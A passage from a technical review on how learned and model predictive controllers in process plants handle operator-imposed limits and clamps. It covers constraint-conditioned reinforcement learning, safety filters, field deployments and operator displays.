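4. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases it tried a promising candidate that the networks disagreed about.

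The site's limits were inequalities in a configuration file. One might keep a chiller's temperature setpoint at or below 42 °F, and another might keep a sensor's highest reading at or below 45 °F. The networks predict the measurements and the software then compares those predictions with the limits, so new limit values or combinations need no retraining, as with an MPC. Luo and colleagues chose this design partly because it is hard to build a policy network whose outputs satisfy so many interacting limits. A limit on a new measurement would need a new network output and data to train it, though the team already retrained the networks every day.

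The limits still caused trouble. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but had never had to write all their rules down. Some limits conflicted, so no candidate action met all of them, and control went back to the rule-based system that normally ran the plant. An operator who adds one conflicting limit to such a controller can therefore unintentionally return the whole plant to rule-based control. In other cases, the rule-based system took actions that the learned controller's limits ruled out, and the team worked with Trane to relax those limits.

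A learned model also needs varied data. The plant's history came from a system with fixed rules that often chose the same actions, so the first networks predicted energy use from the weather and the building's load and ignored the actions. The team fixed this by selecting the inputs for each prediction and by training only on data from the learned controller itself, although it had about ten times as much data from the old system. An operator's clamp could cause a similar problem by moving the plant to conditions with little data. The margin for disagreement makes the controller cautious there, but it can also eliminate every candidate.

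The learned controller and the rule-based one alternated daily for three months at each of two sites, and the learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The two systems stayed within the limits at similar rates, and both broke some limits that turned out to be too tight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The trials measured energy use and compliance over months but did not isolate what happened after someone changed a limit, so the case for the controller's flexibility rests on its design.

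### Planning with a generative model

Some newer controllers plan with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. In these controllers, each sample is a short sequence of states and actions. The controller generates sequences, chooses one, carries out its first action and plans again. *P3* (2026) adds a constraint at run time as a formula that measures how far a plan violates it, without changing the diffusion model.

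Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and Phadake (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, use such a formula to shift the model's probabilities. If $p(\tau)$ is the model's probability of generating a sequence $\tau$, and $c(\tau)$ is a penalty for violating the new constraint, the shifted probability is

$$\tilde p(\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,e^{-\beta\,c(\tau)}$$

The algorithm adjusts $\beta$, the strength of the shift, according to the share of generated sequences that violate the constraint. The constraint can apply to any quantity in the sequences, even one that had no limit during training. Such a planner can therefore accept a new constraint on the tube temperature if its training data included that temperature.

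The check covers the predicted plan, so the real plant can still break the constraint if the predictions are wrong. The formula also can only reweight sequences that the model already generates, so if $p(\tau)$ is almost zero for every sequence that meets the constraint, the planner will rarely find one. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) points out that the region a new constraint allows may lie outside the training data. In its tests, a robot arm had to avoid obstacles absent from training, and a planner that simply pushed its samples away from the obstacles produced jerky movements unlike anything in the data. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) handles simple types of constraint on a walking robot, and relies on further training to produce behaviour that its examples lacked.

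Plant records come mostly from normal operation. Operators usually add a constraint when something is abnormal, which is when a planner trained on those records would have the fewest relevant examples.

### Limits as inputs

A direct remedy is to give the policy the limits as an input and vary them randomly during training. The hope behind this approach, described in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, is that a wide enough training range will include the situations the policy later encounters. The method alone provides no guarantees, either inside or outside that range.

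A brief search of preprints found no process-control experiment that trained a policy under some limits and tested it under others, though one may exist elsewhere. The process examples it found fix the limits before training. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for testing reinforcement learning, writes the limits into the training problem. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) trained a policy to stay some distance inside fixed limits. The policy kept to them with high probability but gave up 8% of the objective. The result doesn't show what the policy would do if an operator moved a limit.

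All the tests the search found with limits not seen in training use simulated robots. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots to run or to move in a circle. A robot incurs a cost whenever it leaves a permitted area or, in the running tasks, exceeds a speed limit. A threshold $\epsilon$ caps the expected total cost of an episode. Training used thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and the tests used every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70, so ten of the test thresholds were new.

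Their method, CCPO, splits the estimate of future reward or cost into two parts:

$$Q(s,a\mid\epsilon)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}z(\epsilon)$$

The features $\psi$ depend on the state $s$ and the action $a$, while the vector $z$ depends only on the threshold, so the algorithm can estimate the costs of actions under thresholds for which it has collected no data. For each threshold, it calculates how often to take each action to earn the most reward within that threshold, and trains the policy to imitate the result. The table compares CCPO with two simpler methods on the new thresholds, which average 40. Excess cost is the average amount above the threshold.

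| Task | CCPO: reward | CCPO: excess cost | Threshold as a plain input: reward | Plain input: excess cost | Blend of two policies: reward | Blend: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 699 | 0.8 | 767 | 6.3 | 699 | 5.6 |
| Car, circle | 402 | 1.5 | 331 | 12.7 | 461 | 9.1 |
| Drone, circle | 626 | 0.5 | 699 | 15.0 | 292 | 7.2 |
| Drone, run | 456 | 0.3 | 355 | 10.0 | 464 | 60.4 |
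| Ant, run | 660 | 3.3 | 626 | 7.8 | 605 | 0.03 |

The plain-input policies did badly at the three training thresholds as well as the new ones. For the car, the published averages imply an excess of about 10 at the training thresholds. Three thresholds were evidently too few for the network to learn what the extra input meant. Training on many random thresholds might have helped, but Yao and colleagues did not test this with the plain-input policies.

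Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess cost of CCPO. The bound shrinks as the number of training thresholds grows, but it applies only to thresholds within an interval that the training thresholds divide evenly. It assumes that the split into $\psi$ and $z$ holds and that $z$ is close to a polynomial in $\epsilon$.

For an operator, the larger problem is probably that the threshold sets how much violation the policy may accumulate, not where the permitted range ends. Lowering a heat limit from 82 to 80 changes what counts as a violation but leaves the threshold the same, so Yao and colleagues' results do not cover it. The closest equivalent to a strict limit is a threshold of zero, and the lowest they tested was 10. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that standard methods mostly satisfy constraints on average once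 training is complete, while process plants typically need them satisfied at every time step, including during training. A threshold on accumulated violation is a better match for limits on running totals, such as a daily cap on emissions.

### Several budgets at once

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy (CDT) on recorded data. CDT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from two running totals, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. After each step, the software subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred from these totals. The operator can enter a different cost budget at the start of a run without retraining the policy.

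CDT doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within its budget, because it imitates runs in its data that had similar reward and constraint totals. In tests with unfamiliar budgets, *GAS* (2026) found that CDT exceeded tight budgets and was too cautious with loose ones. Someone also has to choose the target reward, and if it is too high for the budget, the policy may exceed the budget to reach it.

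With several budgets the conflict gets worse, since each one permits a different reward. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) train a separate network for each constraint to predict a reward achievable within that constraint's budget. Another network weighs these predictions, and a final one chooses the action. They tested the method on simulated robots with three budgets each: one for collisions or leaving the permitted area, one for going too fast and one for going too slowly. The table gives the largest cost as a multiple of its budget, so values above 1 are violations. The figures for familiar combinations are averages over five that appear in the training data.

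| Task | CDT, familiar combinations | CDT, new combinations | CORMA, familiar combinations | CORMA, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 1.62 | 2.15 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Car, circle | 1.08 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Drone, circle | 1.35 | 2.14 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ni and colleagues adapted CDT to take several budgets. The adapted version went over budget on familiar combinations and clearly further over on new ones. Across all nine tasks with new combinations, it averaged 1.85 times the budget and failed every task. CORMA averaged 0.97 times the budget and passed every task, with a normalized reward of 82.4 against 85.2 for CDT.

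These new combinations were close to the familiar ones, since Ni and colleagues drew them from the region they call a slight shift. Small differences also mean little here, because for the car, CORMA exceeded its budgets by 9% on two of the five familiar combinations yet kept within them on the new ones. An average of 0.97 leaves so little margin that some individual runs may well have gone over budget.

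In a harder test, Ni and colleagues removed from the data every complete run that met all the target budgets at once, so the policy had to combine parts of different runs. CDT stayed within its budgets on only one of 12 tasks, while CORMA did so on all 12, with the same average reward of 80.2. A plant would often have similar data, with records of each limit in force at some time but few or none of all the limits in force together.

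### Switching among trained policies

Designers can also train several policies, each with a different balance between reward and cost, and choose among them at run time. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) describes CAPS, which makes this choice at every state. CAPS predicts the future reward and cost of each policy and selects the one with the highest reward among those within the current cost limit. Chemingui and colleagues report better results than existing methods across 38 benchmark tasks. In a later comparison by Ni and colleagues, CAPS stayed within the cost limit on seven of ten tasks, with an average reward of about 79, compared with 85 for CORMA.

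The selection is only as reliable as the cost predictions. If the operator sets a limit tighter than the most cautious policy can meet, no policy qualifies, so the designers need to provide a fallback in advance. The method cannot handle a limit on a new quantity unless someone trains a predictor for that quantity, and even then the policies have not been trained to favour meeting the limit.

Blending the actions of policies learned for two different limits can give an action for a limit between them. In the furnace, averaging the actions for tube limits of −4 and −6 gives exactly the right action for −5. But if burner 1 is capped at +2.5, the cap becomes active between the two limits, and the blend leaves the stream a third of a degree colder than necessary. This error is small because the furnace is linear. For the running drone in Yao and colleagues' tests, blending exceeded new thresholds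 by an average of 60.

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a building's heat pump and trained reinforcement learning controllers with 12 different weights on discomfort. Each weight gave a different balance between energy use and comfort, and an MPC with a range of weights produced nearly the same set of balances. For this building, the choice of weight affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm. An operator can change the MPC's weight by typing a number, but changing the learned controller's weight requires another policy.

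### Retraining after the limit changes

If engineers have a good simulation, they can add the new constraint to it and continue training the existing policy. Of the remedies for a policy network, only this one works for a quantity the network has never had to limit. It requires a simulation that models that quantity correctly and an operator who can wait for the training.

Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, used an aircraft fuel-transfer system to test a learned policy that adapts to faults. Their method frequently updates a model of the system from recent data and retrains the policy on that model. The policy also learns directly on the system. The method does not have to diagnose a fault first. A frozen valve would show up in the data like any other change, but the model can reflect it only after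 some data have arrived, and the old policy may run the system until then.

*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The method uses operating data collected after deployment to correct a policy learned from an imperfect model, not to adapt it to a new limit. Ni and colleagues tested new limits by retraining policies on a few recorded runs that met the new budgets. CORMA met all three budgets in fewer training steps than the alternatives. On a plant, such runs may not exist until somebody has operated the unit by hand under the new limits.

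Retraining also produces a new policy, which somebody has to check before it runs the plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) describes such a check for policies on a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process. The check searches for the conditions where a policy starts to fail, then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains, with a conventional controller as the fallback. In the simulations, 4.4% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The check's statistical guarantee holds under conditions agreed before deployment. A new limit presumably changes those conditions, so the check would have to run again. An operator who needs a limit within a minute or so would have to rely on a filter, or on the conventional controller, until the retraining and the check were finished.

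## Learned policies that set targets for a constraint-enforcing controller

In a hierarchical design, a learned policy chooses setpoints or targets, and an MPC or the base-layer loops carry them out within limits that operators can change. A new limit takes effect at the lower controller's next cycle, without retraining the policy. But the limit may put one of the policy's targets out of reach, and its other targets may depend on that one being met.

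*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* predicts that learning will succeed in plants mostly by augmenting existing control, not replacing it. A hierarchical design also has outputs that operators can read. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the learned part tunes an operating recipe, a sequence of ramps and constant settings that each last until some condition is met. An operator who distrusts one ramp could presumably change it and keep the rest, although the paper tests its method only on a simulated polymerization reactor.

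### One clamp in two layers

In the two-burner furnace, the stream temperature is $T=2u_1+u_2$ and the tube temperature is $S=u_1+1.5u_2$. Suppose a policy sends a target for $T$ every five minutes, and an MPC moves the burners every minute. The MPC also has an upper limit of 0 on $S$, which takes priority over the target. If the policy sends a target of +8, the MPC reaches it by moving burner 1 by +6 and burner 2 by −4.

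An operator then caps burner 1 at +3. The tube limit now allows at most −2 at burner 2, so the stream can reach only $2\times 3-2=+4$. The MPC settles there, as close to the stream's target as both limits allow.

If the policy receives only the feed properties and prices, it keeps sending +8. That is harmless in the furnace, but it can do harm when a policy chooses several targets to go together. Hwang and Mukund (2022), in *FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence*, describe a learned controller on a catalytic cracker that cut the feed to allow a higher riser temperature, which raised profit. Both work for Imubit, which supplies the controller. Suppose an operator of such a unit capped the riser temperature at its present value, and the policy did not receive the cap. The policy would still cut the feed, but the temperature could not rise, so the unit would lose throughput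 without any benefit.

A policy that raises its target in response to the shortfall can cause an overshoot later. Suppose the furnace policy learned to raise its target every five minutes by a tenth of the gap between the stream and +8. While the cap holds the gap at 4 degrees, the target climbs by 0.4 each time and reaches its ceiling, say +20, after two and a half hours. When the operator lifts the cap, the MPC moves burner 1 from +3 to +15 and burner 2 from −2 to −10 to reach +20, and the stream could overshoot +8 by as much as 12 degrees. This is windup, but it happens one layer above the loops where engineers usually guard against it.

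### What the lower controller has to send back

The lower controller can prevent both problems if it reports the achievable target, the active limits and the values it applied.

The achievable target is the resting value the steady-state optimizer calculated for $T$, here +4. The measured temperature is a poor substitute because a stream that is 4 degrees short may be stuck or still warming up, and the measurement is the same in both cases until the plant settles. The resting value, by contrast, differs from the requested target in the first cycle after the clamp. If the policy starts each new target from the achievable one, its target stays at +4.4 instead of climbing to +20. Once the operator lifts the cap, the stream closes half of the remaining gap in about 35 minutes, without overshooting.

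The active limits are the cap on burner 1 and the limit on the tube. Knowing which limits are active matters because the best response can differ even when the achievable target is the same. A policy that also sets the oil flow could respond to a burner cap by reducing the flow, since the same fuel then heats less oil by more degrees. If the operator had instead capped the stream temperature at +4, the achievable target would be the same, but reducing the flow would not help.

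The applied values are the fuel flows the loops delivered, which differ from the MPC's plan if a loop is in manual. These values also matter when engineers later train a model on plant records. If a record pairs a target of +8 with a stream at +4 but leaves out the cap, the model would learn that targets have half their real effect.

These signals help only if the policy was trained with them. In normal operation, the achievable target nearly always equals the requested one, so a policy trained on normal data learns little about using the difference. The Imubit article in PTQ describes using the remedy from the previous section, training with random limits, together with random prices and process states in millions of simulated situations. This is the supplier's own account, and it includes no separate test on unfamiliar limits.

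The simulation should also include the lower controller, because that controller determines how the plant responds to a target. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) uses a simulation of the supervisory and local control logic as well as the equipment. Calibration with plant data left several parameters at the edge of their allowed ranges, which points to errors in the model or the measurements.

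The policy can also update its targets too quickly for the controller below it. Tan (2025), also of Imubit, writes that the learned targets go either to the plant's main control system or to its existing MPC, and can update every two to five minutes. By Skogestad's rule that a lower layer should be four to ten times faster than the one above, this interval suits a flow loop that settles in seconds but not an MPC that needs an hour to reach a new target. With such an MPC, the policy would change targets while the plant was still responding to earlier ones, and a clamp would make the plant's slow response even harder to interpret.

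### Predictive safety filters

A policy can also propose moves of the MVs directly, with a predictive safety filter between it and the plant. Unlike a one-step projection, this filter plans several steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the basic version roughly as follows:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_L-u_0\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathbb X,\;\; u_i\in\mathbb U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S$$

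Here $u_L$ is the policy's proposal, $f$ is the plant model, and $\mathbb X$ and $\mathbb U$ are the permitted states and moves. The terminal set $\mathcal S$ contains states from which a known backup controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. The filter applies $u_0$, the first move of the plan. If some plan starts with the policy's proposal and ends in $\mathcal S$, the filter applies the proposal unchanged.

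The filter keeps the rest of the plan in reserve. If it cannot find a new full-length plan in the next cycle, it solves a problem one step shorter, whose constraints the remainder of the old plan already satisfies. It can keep shortening the problem until the plant reaches $\mathcal S$ and the backup controller takes over. With an exact model, one safe plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the plant safe from then on.

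For an inexact model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits step by step along the plan. They prove that the plant then stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, provided that the model's error is small enough for the tightening used. In their simulated test, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum upright without passing 185°. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, and never broke a limit, whereas the same algorithm without the filter did. The margins were wide, with the published settings reducing the 185° limit to about 114° by the last of the 20 planned steps.

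The proof assumes fixed limits. The filter makes each reserve plan to satisfy the limits in force at the time, so the plan stays valid if an operator later loosens a limit but may not if the operator tightens one.

Suppose a tank has a capacity of 10,000 units and is half full. It receives 100 units a minute, and its pump can remove up to 120. The terminal set contains every level up to 80%, since the pump can hold the tank at any of them. An operator then caps the pump at 90 units a minute to spare a worn bearing. The level now has to rise, so the pump can't hold the tank at any level.

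If the software recalculates the terminal set with the new cap, the set is empty and the filter immediately fails to find a plan, although the tank is hours from overflowing. The resulting alarm is correct, but the filter no longer supplies an action. If the software keeps the old terminal set, a filter that plans 20 minutes ahead keeps finding plans until the level reaches 78%, 4 hours and 40 minutes later. It then follows its last plan for 20 minutes and hands over to a backup controller designed for a pump without the cap. Recalculating is better, and the software could do it before accepting the limit, while the operator is still at the screen.

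Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, address the case where the filter has no solution. Even minor errors in the design assumptions can cause this when a solution is most needed. Their version solves two problems in each cycle. The first finds the smallest violation of the state limits that makes a plan possible. The second finds the action closest to the proposed one, with the state limits relaxed by that amount and the MV limits kept hard.

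They prove that, with a suitable tightening and a condition on the last planned state, the plant converges back to the safe states from a larger region around them. Softening the limits alone does not guarantee this. They demonstrate the method in simulation on a small linear example and a vehicle. For the tank, the method would supply an action, presumably pumping at 90, but there would be no safe state to return to until the operator raised the cap.

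### An MPC tuned by learning

Learning can also adjust the costs or the model inside an MPC. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an MPC follows the optimal policy if it has a perfect model and a suitable cost on the final state, but that fitting an imperfect model to plant data does not necessarily lead to the best decisions and can be counterproductive.

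Reinforcement learning can instead adjust the MPC using the plant's actual costs. Suppose, with invented prices, that fuel costs 1.8 per unit at burner 1 and 1 per unit at burner 2. The MPC's model assumes that a unit of fuel warms the stream by 2 degrees at burner 1 and 1 degree at burner 2, so the MPC prefers burner 1, whose heat appears to cost 0.9 per degree. If burner 1 really warms the stream by only 1.5 degrees per unit, its heat costs 1.2 per degree, and burner 2 is cheaper. Raising burner 1's fuel cost in the MPC above 2 per unit makes the MPC choose burner 2, even though the model is still wrong.

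A clamp can expose costs that this learning left undetermined. While burner 2 is free to move, learned costs of 2.1 and 5 for burner 1 lead to the same action, so training doesn't favor either. Once an operator freezes burner 2, the MPC has to decide whether to use heat from burner 1. If each degree of stream temperature earns 2, the heat is worth using, because its real cost is 1.2 per degree. With a learned cost of 5, it appears to cost 2.5 per degree, so the MPC lets the stream cool to its lower limit. Engineers could reduce the problem by freezing each burner during some of the training, but the model's error would remain, so the MPC would still compensate for a clamp by the wrong amount until feedback corrected it.

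### When the model is wrong or the limits conflict

| | Policy above an MPC | Predictive safety filter | MPC tuned by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned part sets | Targets | MV moves | Costs or model |
| A new limit on an MV | Holds | Holds if the filter finds an action | Holds |
| The model is wrong | CVs can cross their limits until feedback corrects the predictions | Limits hold with the chosen probability if the error stays within the assumed bound | CVs can cross their limits until feedback corrects the predictions |
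| No plan meets every limit | The MPC crosses soft or low-ranked CV limits | The basic version has no action; the softened one moves back towards safe states, if any exist | The MPC crosses soft or low-ranked CV limits |

In the first design, every guarantee comes from the MPC. This makes the design fairly easy to assess, because engineers already know how an industrial MPC behaves when limits conflict. An MPC with only hard limits would have the same problem as the basic filter.

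The filter offers the strongest guarantee, but operators tend to add limits in abnormal conditions, when the model's error is most likely to exceed its bound. A plant could combine the designs, for example by having a policy set targets for a tuned MPC, but it would then face both windup in the top layer and conditions the tuned cost function doesn't account for.

### Live use in plants

Companies that run learned controllers in real plants have published more about savings than about overrides. The best-documented case is a butadiene purification column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The learned policy there, from the control-system supplier Yokogawa, directly sets two valves to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes.

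Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. For six months, operators reviewed the learned policy's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy then ran a column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and it has now been in use for more than four years. Rule-based limits restrict its actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa said in a joint statement that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control (Yokogawa, 2023).

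In both accounts, operators override the policy by taking over completely. Neither describes an operator holding one valve while the policy moves the other, which could be awkward because it would remove the coordination between the valves. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain that the policy can operate both valves at the same time but a person cannot. They also recall operators phoning during the 35-day run to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

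ENEOS (2024) announced that an AI system it developed with the software company Preferred Networks had been running a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery continuously since that January. The system monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves. In the release, ENEOS does not name the learning method or say what operators can override. Partial overrides would be much more useful there than at Yokkaichi, because an operator could hold one valve and leave the other 12 to the system.

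In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several coordinated learned agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), early results showed that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, and needed fewer manual interventions. These are a supplier's figures from an evaluation still in progress. The announcement does not list the variables the agents move or the overrides operators have. It is also unclear whether the other agents receive a clamp placed on one of them.

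At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, Evonik uses models trained on more than a million simulations to recommend operating points for separating 1-butene, and operators decide whether to apply them. Its researchers associate the operators' dashboard with a 6% cut in daily steam use, but their before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported in November 2026 that automatic transfer of the results to the control system was still in development. An operator who has clamped a valve can ignore a recommendation that no longer makes sense. Automatic transfer would remove that check, so the software would need data on the clamp.

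Operators may also reject targets that they could carry out. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, which examines a deployment on a real energy system, notes that a well-performing policy can run a plant very differently from the familiar rules, which can reduce acceptance. That deployment restricted the policy to a fixed list of setpoints, which made operation steadier but left less room for savings.

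The clearest descriptions of partial overrides come from Imubit, the supplier of the cracker controller. The learned part adjusts the total feed, the riser temperature and the flows of several feeds, including heavy residue. Imubit's *Operations Center* claims that operators constrain the network to their chosen limits in real time, and another Imubit page says that engineers set the ranges within which operators can change constraints. Many MPCs already keep operator limits inside engineering limits in this way. The PTQ article reports that one refiner's controller raised profit by 40,000 dollars a day, which is also a supplier's figure.

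A brief search found no independent test of how such a controller's other targets respond when an operator changes one limit. A plant could run a simple test by slightly tightening a limit the unit is already running against and watching the next few updates. If the measured variable moves but none of the targets do, the learned layer is probably not using the limit.

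## What operators know when control is divided

Situation awareness is a person's working knowledge of a changing system. Researchers commonly divide it into Mica Endsley's three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding why, and projecting what will happen next. Mode awareness, the part that concerns the automation, is knowing what mode each controller is in and how it behaves in that mode.

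A plant under a partial override has no single mode. In a controller with ten MVs, the optimizer might be moving six of them and keeping two at a limit, while the operator has frozen one with equal limits and put the loop beneath another in manual. The screen shows the controller as on throughout. To follow such a unit, the operator needs four kinds of knowledge:

| What the operator needs to know | Where the answer is | Why it is easy to miss |
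|---|---|---|
| Which variables the optimizer can still move | The status and limits of each MV, and the mode of its loop | An MV frozen by equal limits can still have a normal status |
| Which limits are active | Each variable's resting value, compared with its limits | Someone has to make the comparison for every variable |
| Where the optimizer is taking the unit | The resting values | The unit may take an hour to get there |
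| What the optimizer will do if one more variable is fixed | Nowhere, until someone calculates it | The answer changes with every freeze |

### A gain table that changes with every freeze

The distillation column's gain table in the first section gives the effect of each MV while the other two stay fixed. This is what an operator needs when running the column by hand. When an optimizer holds both compositions on target, it responds to extra reflux by changing heat and feed, so the total effect of the reflux differs from the value in the table.

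Engineers calculate the total effect with an operation called partial pivoting, which Elnawawi and colleagues describe as common in industry but rare in academic papers. It splits the gain matrix into four blocks:

$$K' = K_{22}-K_{21}K_{11}^{-1}K_{12}$$

$K_{11}$ contains the gains of the free MVs on the CVs that the controller is holding, and $K_{21}$ contains their gains on all the other CVs. $K_{12}$ and $K_{22}$ contain the corresponding gains for the fixed MVs. $K'$ contains the gains of the fixed MVs on the other CVs after the optimizer has compensated. The −2 for the furnace tube came from this calculation with one free MV.

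For the column, one more unit of reflux has these effects:

| Situation | Lower temperature | Pressure drop |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, heat and feed unchanged | −4.35 | +0.0024 |
| Optimizer holds both compositions with heat and feed | −0.70 | +0.0115 |
| Feed frozen too, optimizer holds the overhead composition with heat | +0.72 | +0.0118 |

Adding a unit of reflux to cool the lower part of the column lowers the temperature there by more than 4 degrees in manual but by less than 1 degree under the optimizer. If the feed is frozen as well, the temperature rises. A modest model error could reverse the signs of the two smaller temperature changes, but reflux has clearly lost most of its effect on that temperature. Its effect on the pressure drop is almost five times as large as in manual. Elnawawi and colleagues add that pivoting can reduce a gain to zero, in which case operators can no longer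 use the MV to move that CV.

Divided control can be harder to follow than full manual or full automatic control, mainly because the operator can't easily tell why a variable moved. In manual, the operator's moves have the effects that experience on the unit suggests. Under full automation, the operator has changed nothing, so any movement of a manipulated variable comes from the controller, and the operator can judge it by whether the results stay in range. When control is divided, the controller might raise heat to compensate for the operator's change, to respond to colder feed, or to try to increase profit. An ordinary trend plot looks the same in all three cases, and the compensation may arrive several minutes after the action that caused it.

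An operator's change to one variable can also affect others that seem unrelated. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) gives an example from the gain matrix of the Burnaby refinery's cracker, with the gains rescaled for confidentiality. Raising the first MV by one unit raises the fourteenth CV. The controller may offset this by cutting the third MV, which affects that CV so weakly that the cut has to be 60 units. The cut also lowers the second CV, which the first MV does not directly affect. An operator who raised the first MV would see the second CV fall for no apparent reason.

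Simple loops do not produce such surprises. *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) attributes operators' wide acceptance of these loops to their clear relation between cause and effect. Mixed control need not be confusing either. An operator can learn the few possible responses of a controller with two or three manipulated variables, and fixing a variable that the optimizer hardly uses changes little.

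A learned policy provides less information to display than an MPC does. The status signals can still show which valves it moves, but a policy that maps measurements directly to actions may have no planned resting value and no list of active limits. It also has no gain matrix to pivot, so engineers would have to run it on a simulation of the plant to find out what it would do with one more valve fixed. They could do this in advance, but it would be hard to do while an operator waits.

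### The MPC Elucidator

The best-known attempt to help operators of these controllers is the MPC Elucidator, a display that Guerlain and colleagues designed around 2000. They began with a cognitive task analysis, studying what operators have to notice, work out and decide to do their job. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose its behaviour or adjust it.

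Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare reproduce some of the old screens. One screen covers a single CV, the bed temperature in a cracker's regenerator, and has about thirty fields. The temperature is 579.3, its resting value is 581.36, and its limits are 400 and 600. Another field gives a "linear objective coefficient" of −1.00, which means the optimizer is trying to raise the temperature. This information is useful to someone who knows where to look and what a negative coefficient means. The MVs the optimizer could use to raise the temperature are on other screens.

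Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer (2005) explain why such screens fail in *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same*, a patent assigned to Honeywell. Users have to read the numbers and work out how close each value is to its limits. Trend plots show this better but take up so much space that users look at them a few at a time. The gain matrix relates MVs to CVs, but according to the patent, generally only process engineers use it often. The operators who set the clamps were therefore unlikely to consult the table they needed to predict the effects.

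The new design replaces the numbers with a small gauge for each variable. Two long lines mark the engineers' hard limits, two shorter lines between them mark the operator's limits, and a circle marks the current value. A clamp appears as two short lines close together between widely spaced long ones. The circle changes colour as the value nears or passes a limit, and other marks show whether the optimizer is maximizing the variable, minimizing it, holding it at a setpoint or drawing it towards a resting value. A separate mark indicates windup. The gauges sit along the edges of a gain matrix, next to the variables they describe, and selecting one brings up its details on the same screen.

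Such a display shows almost at a glance which limits are active, and its optimization marks show which way the optimizer is trying to move. Predicting the effect of another freeze requires a calculation, and the MIT slides list a "what-if" function among those a display should support. They also warn that designers have to keep an aid's rules up to date as the plant changes, and that people may come to trust its recommendations too readily.

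Guerlain and colleagues present the work as a design case study. They claim that good interface design can greatly reduce the complexity of operating advanced automation and improve people's understanding of it, but the abstract mentions no trial that measured either effect. The design is well reasoned, and a plant could test whether it helps operators spot a clamp sooner. Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that companies had not installed the product as widely as expected, and they found many of the problems it addressed still present in commercial software two decades later.

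### Finding the clamp that causes the trouble

Elnawawi and colleagues note that modern controllers are large. The one on the Burnaby cracker has more than 100 variables, each with a measured value, a resting value and two limits, which makes over 400 trends. Some faults are obvious, such as a resting value that jumps back and forth between limits. Clamps are harder to find because the variable that misbehaves is often not the one somebody clamped.

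In their sample matrix of eight CVs and six MVs, CV 7 has gone above its upper limit. Only MV 1 and MV 2 affect it, but they also affect four other CVs, any of which could be involved. Suppose an operator clamped MV 1 on an earlier shift. The optimizer can then lower CV 7 only by cutting MV 2, and given the gains in the matrix, this raises CV 2 by about 5 units for every unit it takes off CV 7. If CV 2 is at its own upper limit and has higher priority, CV 7 stays above its limit. The remedy is to lift the clamp on MV 1, but the clamp may be on a different page of the display from the alarm.

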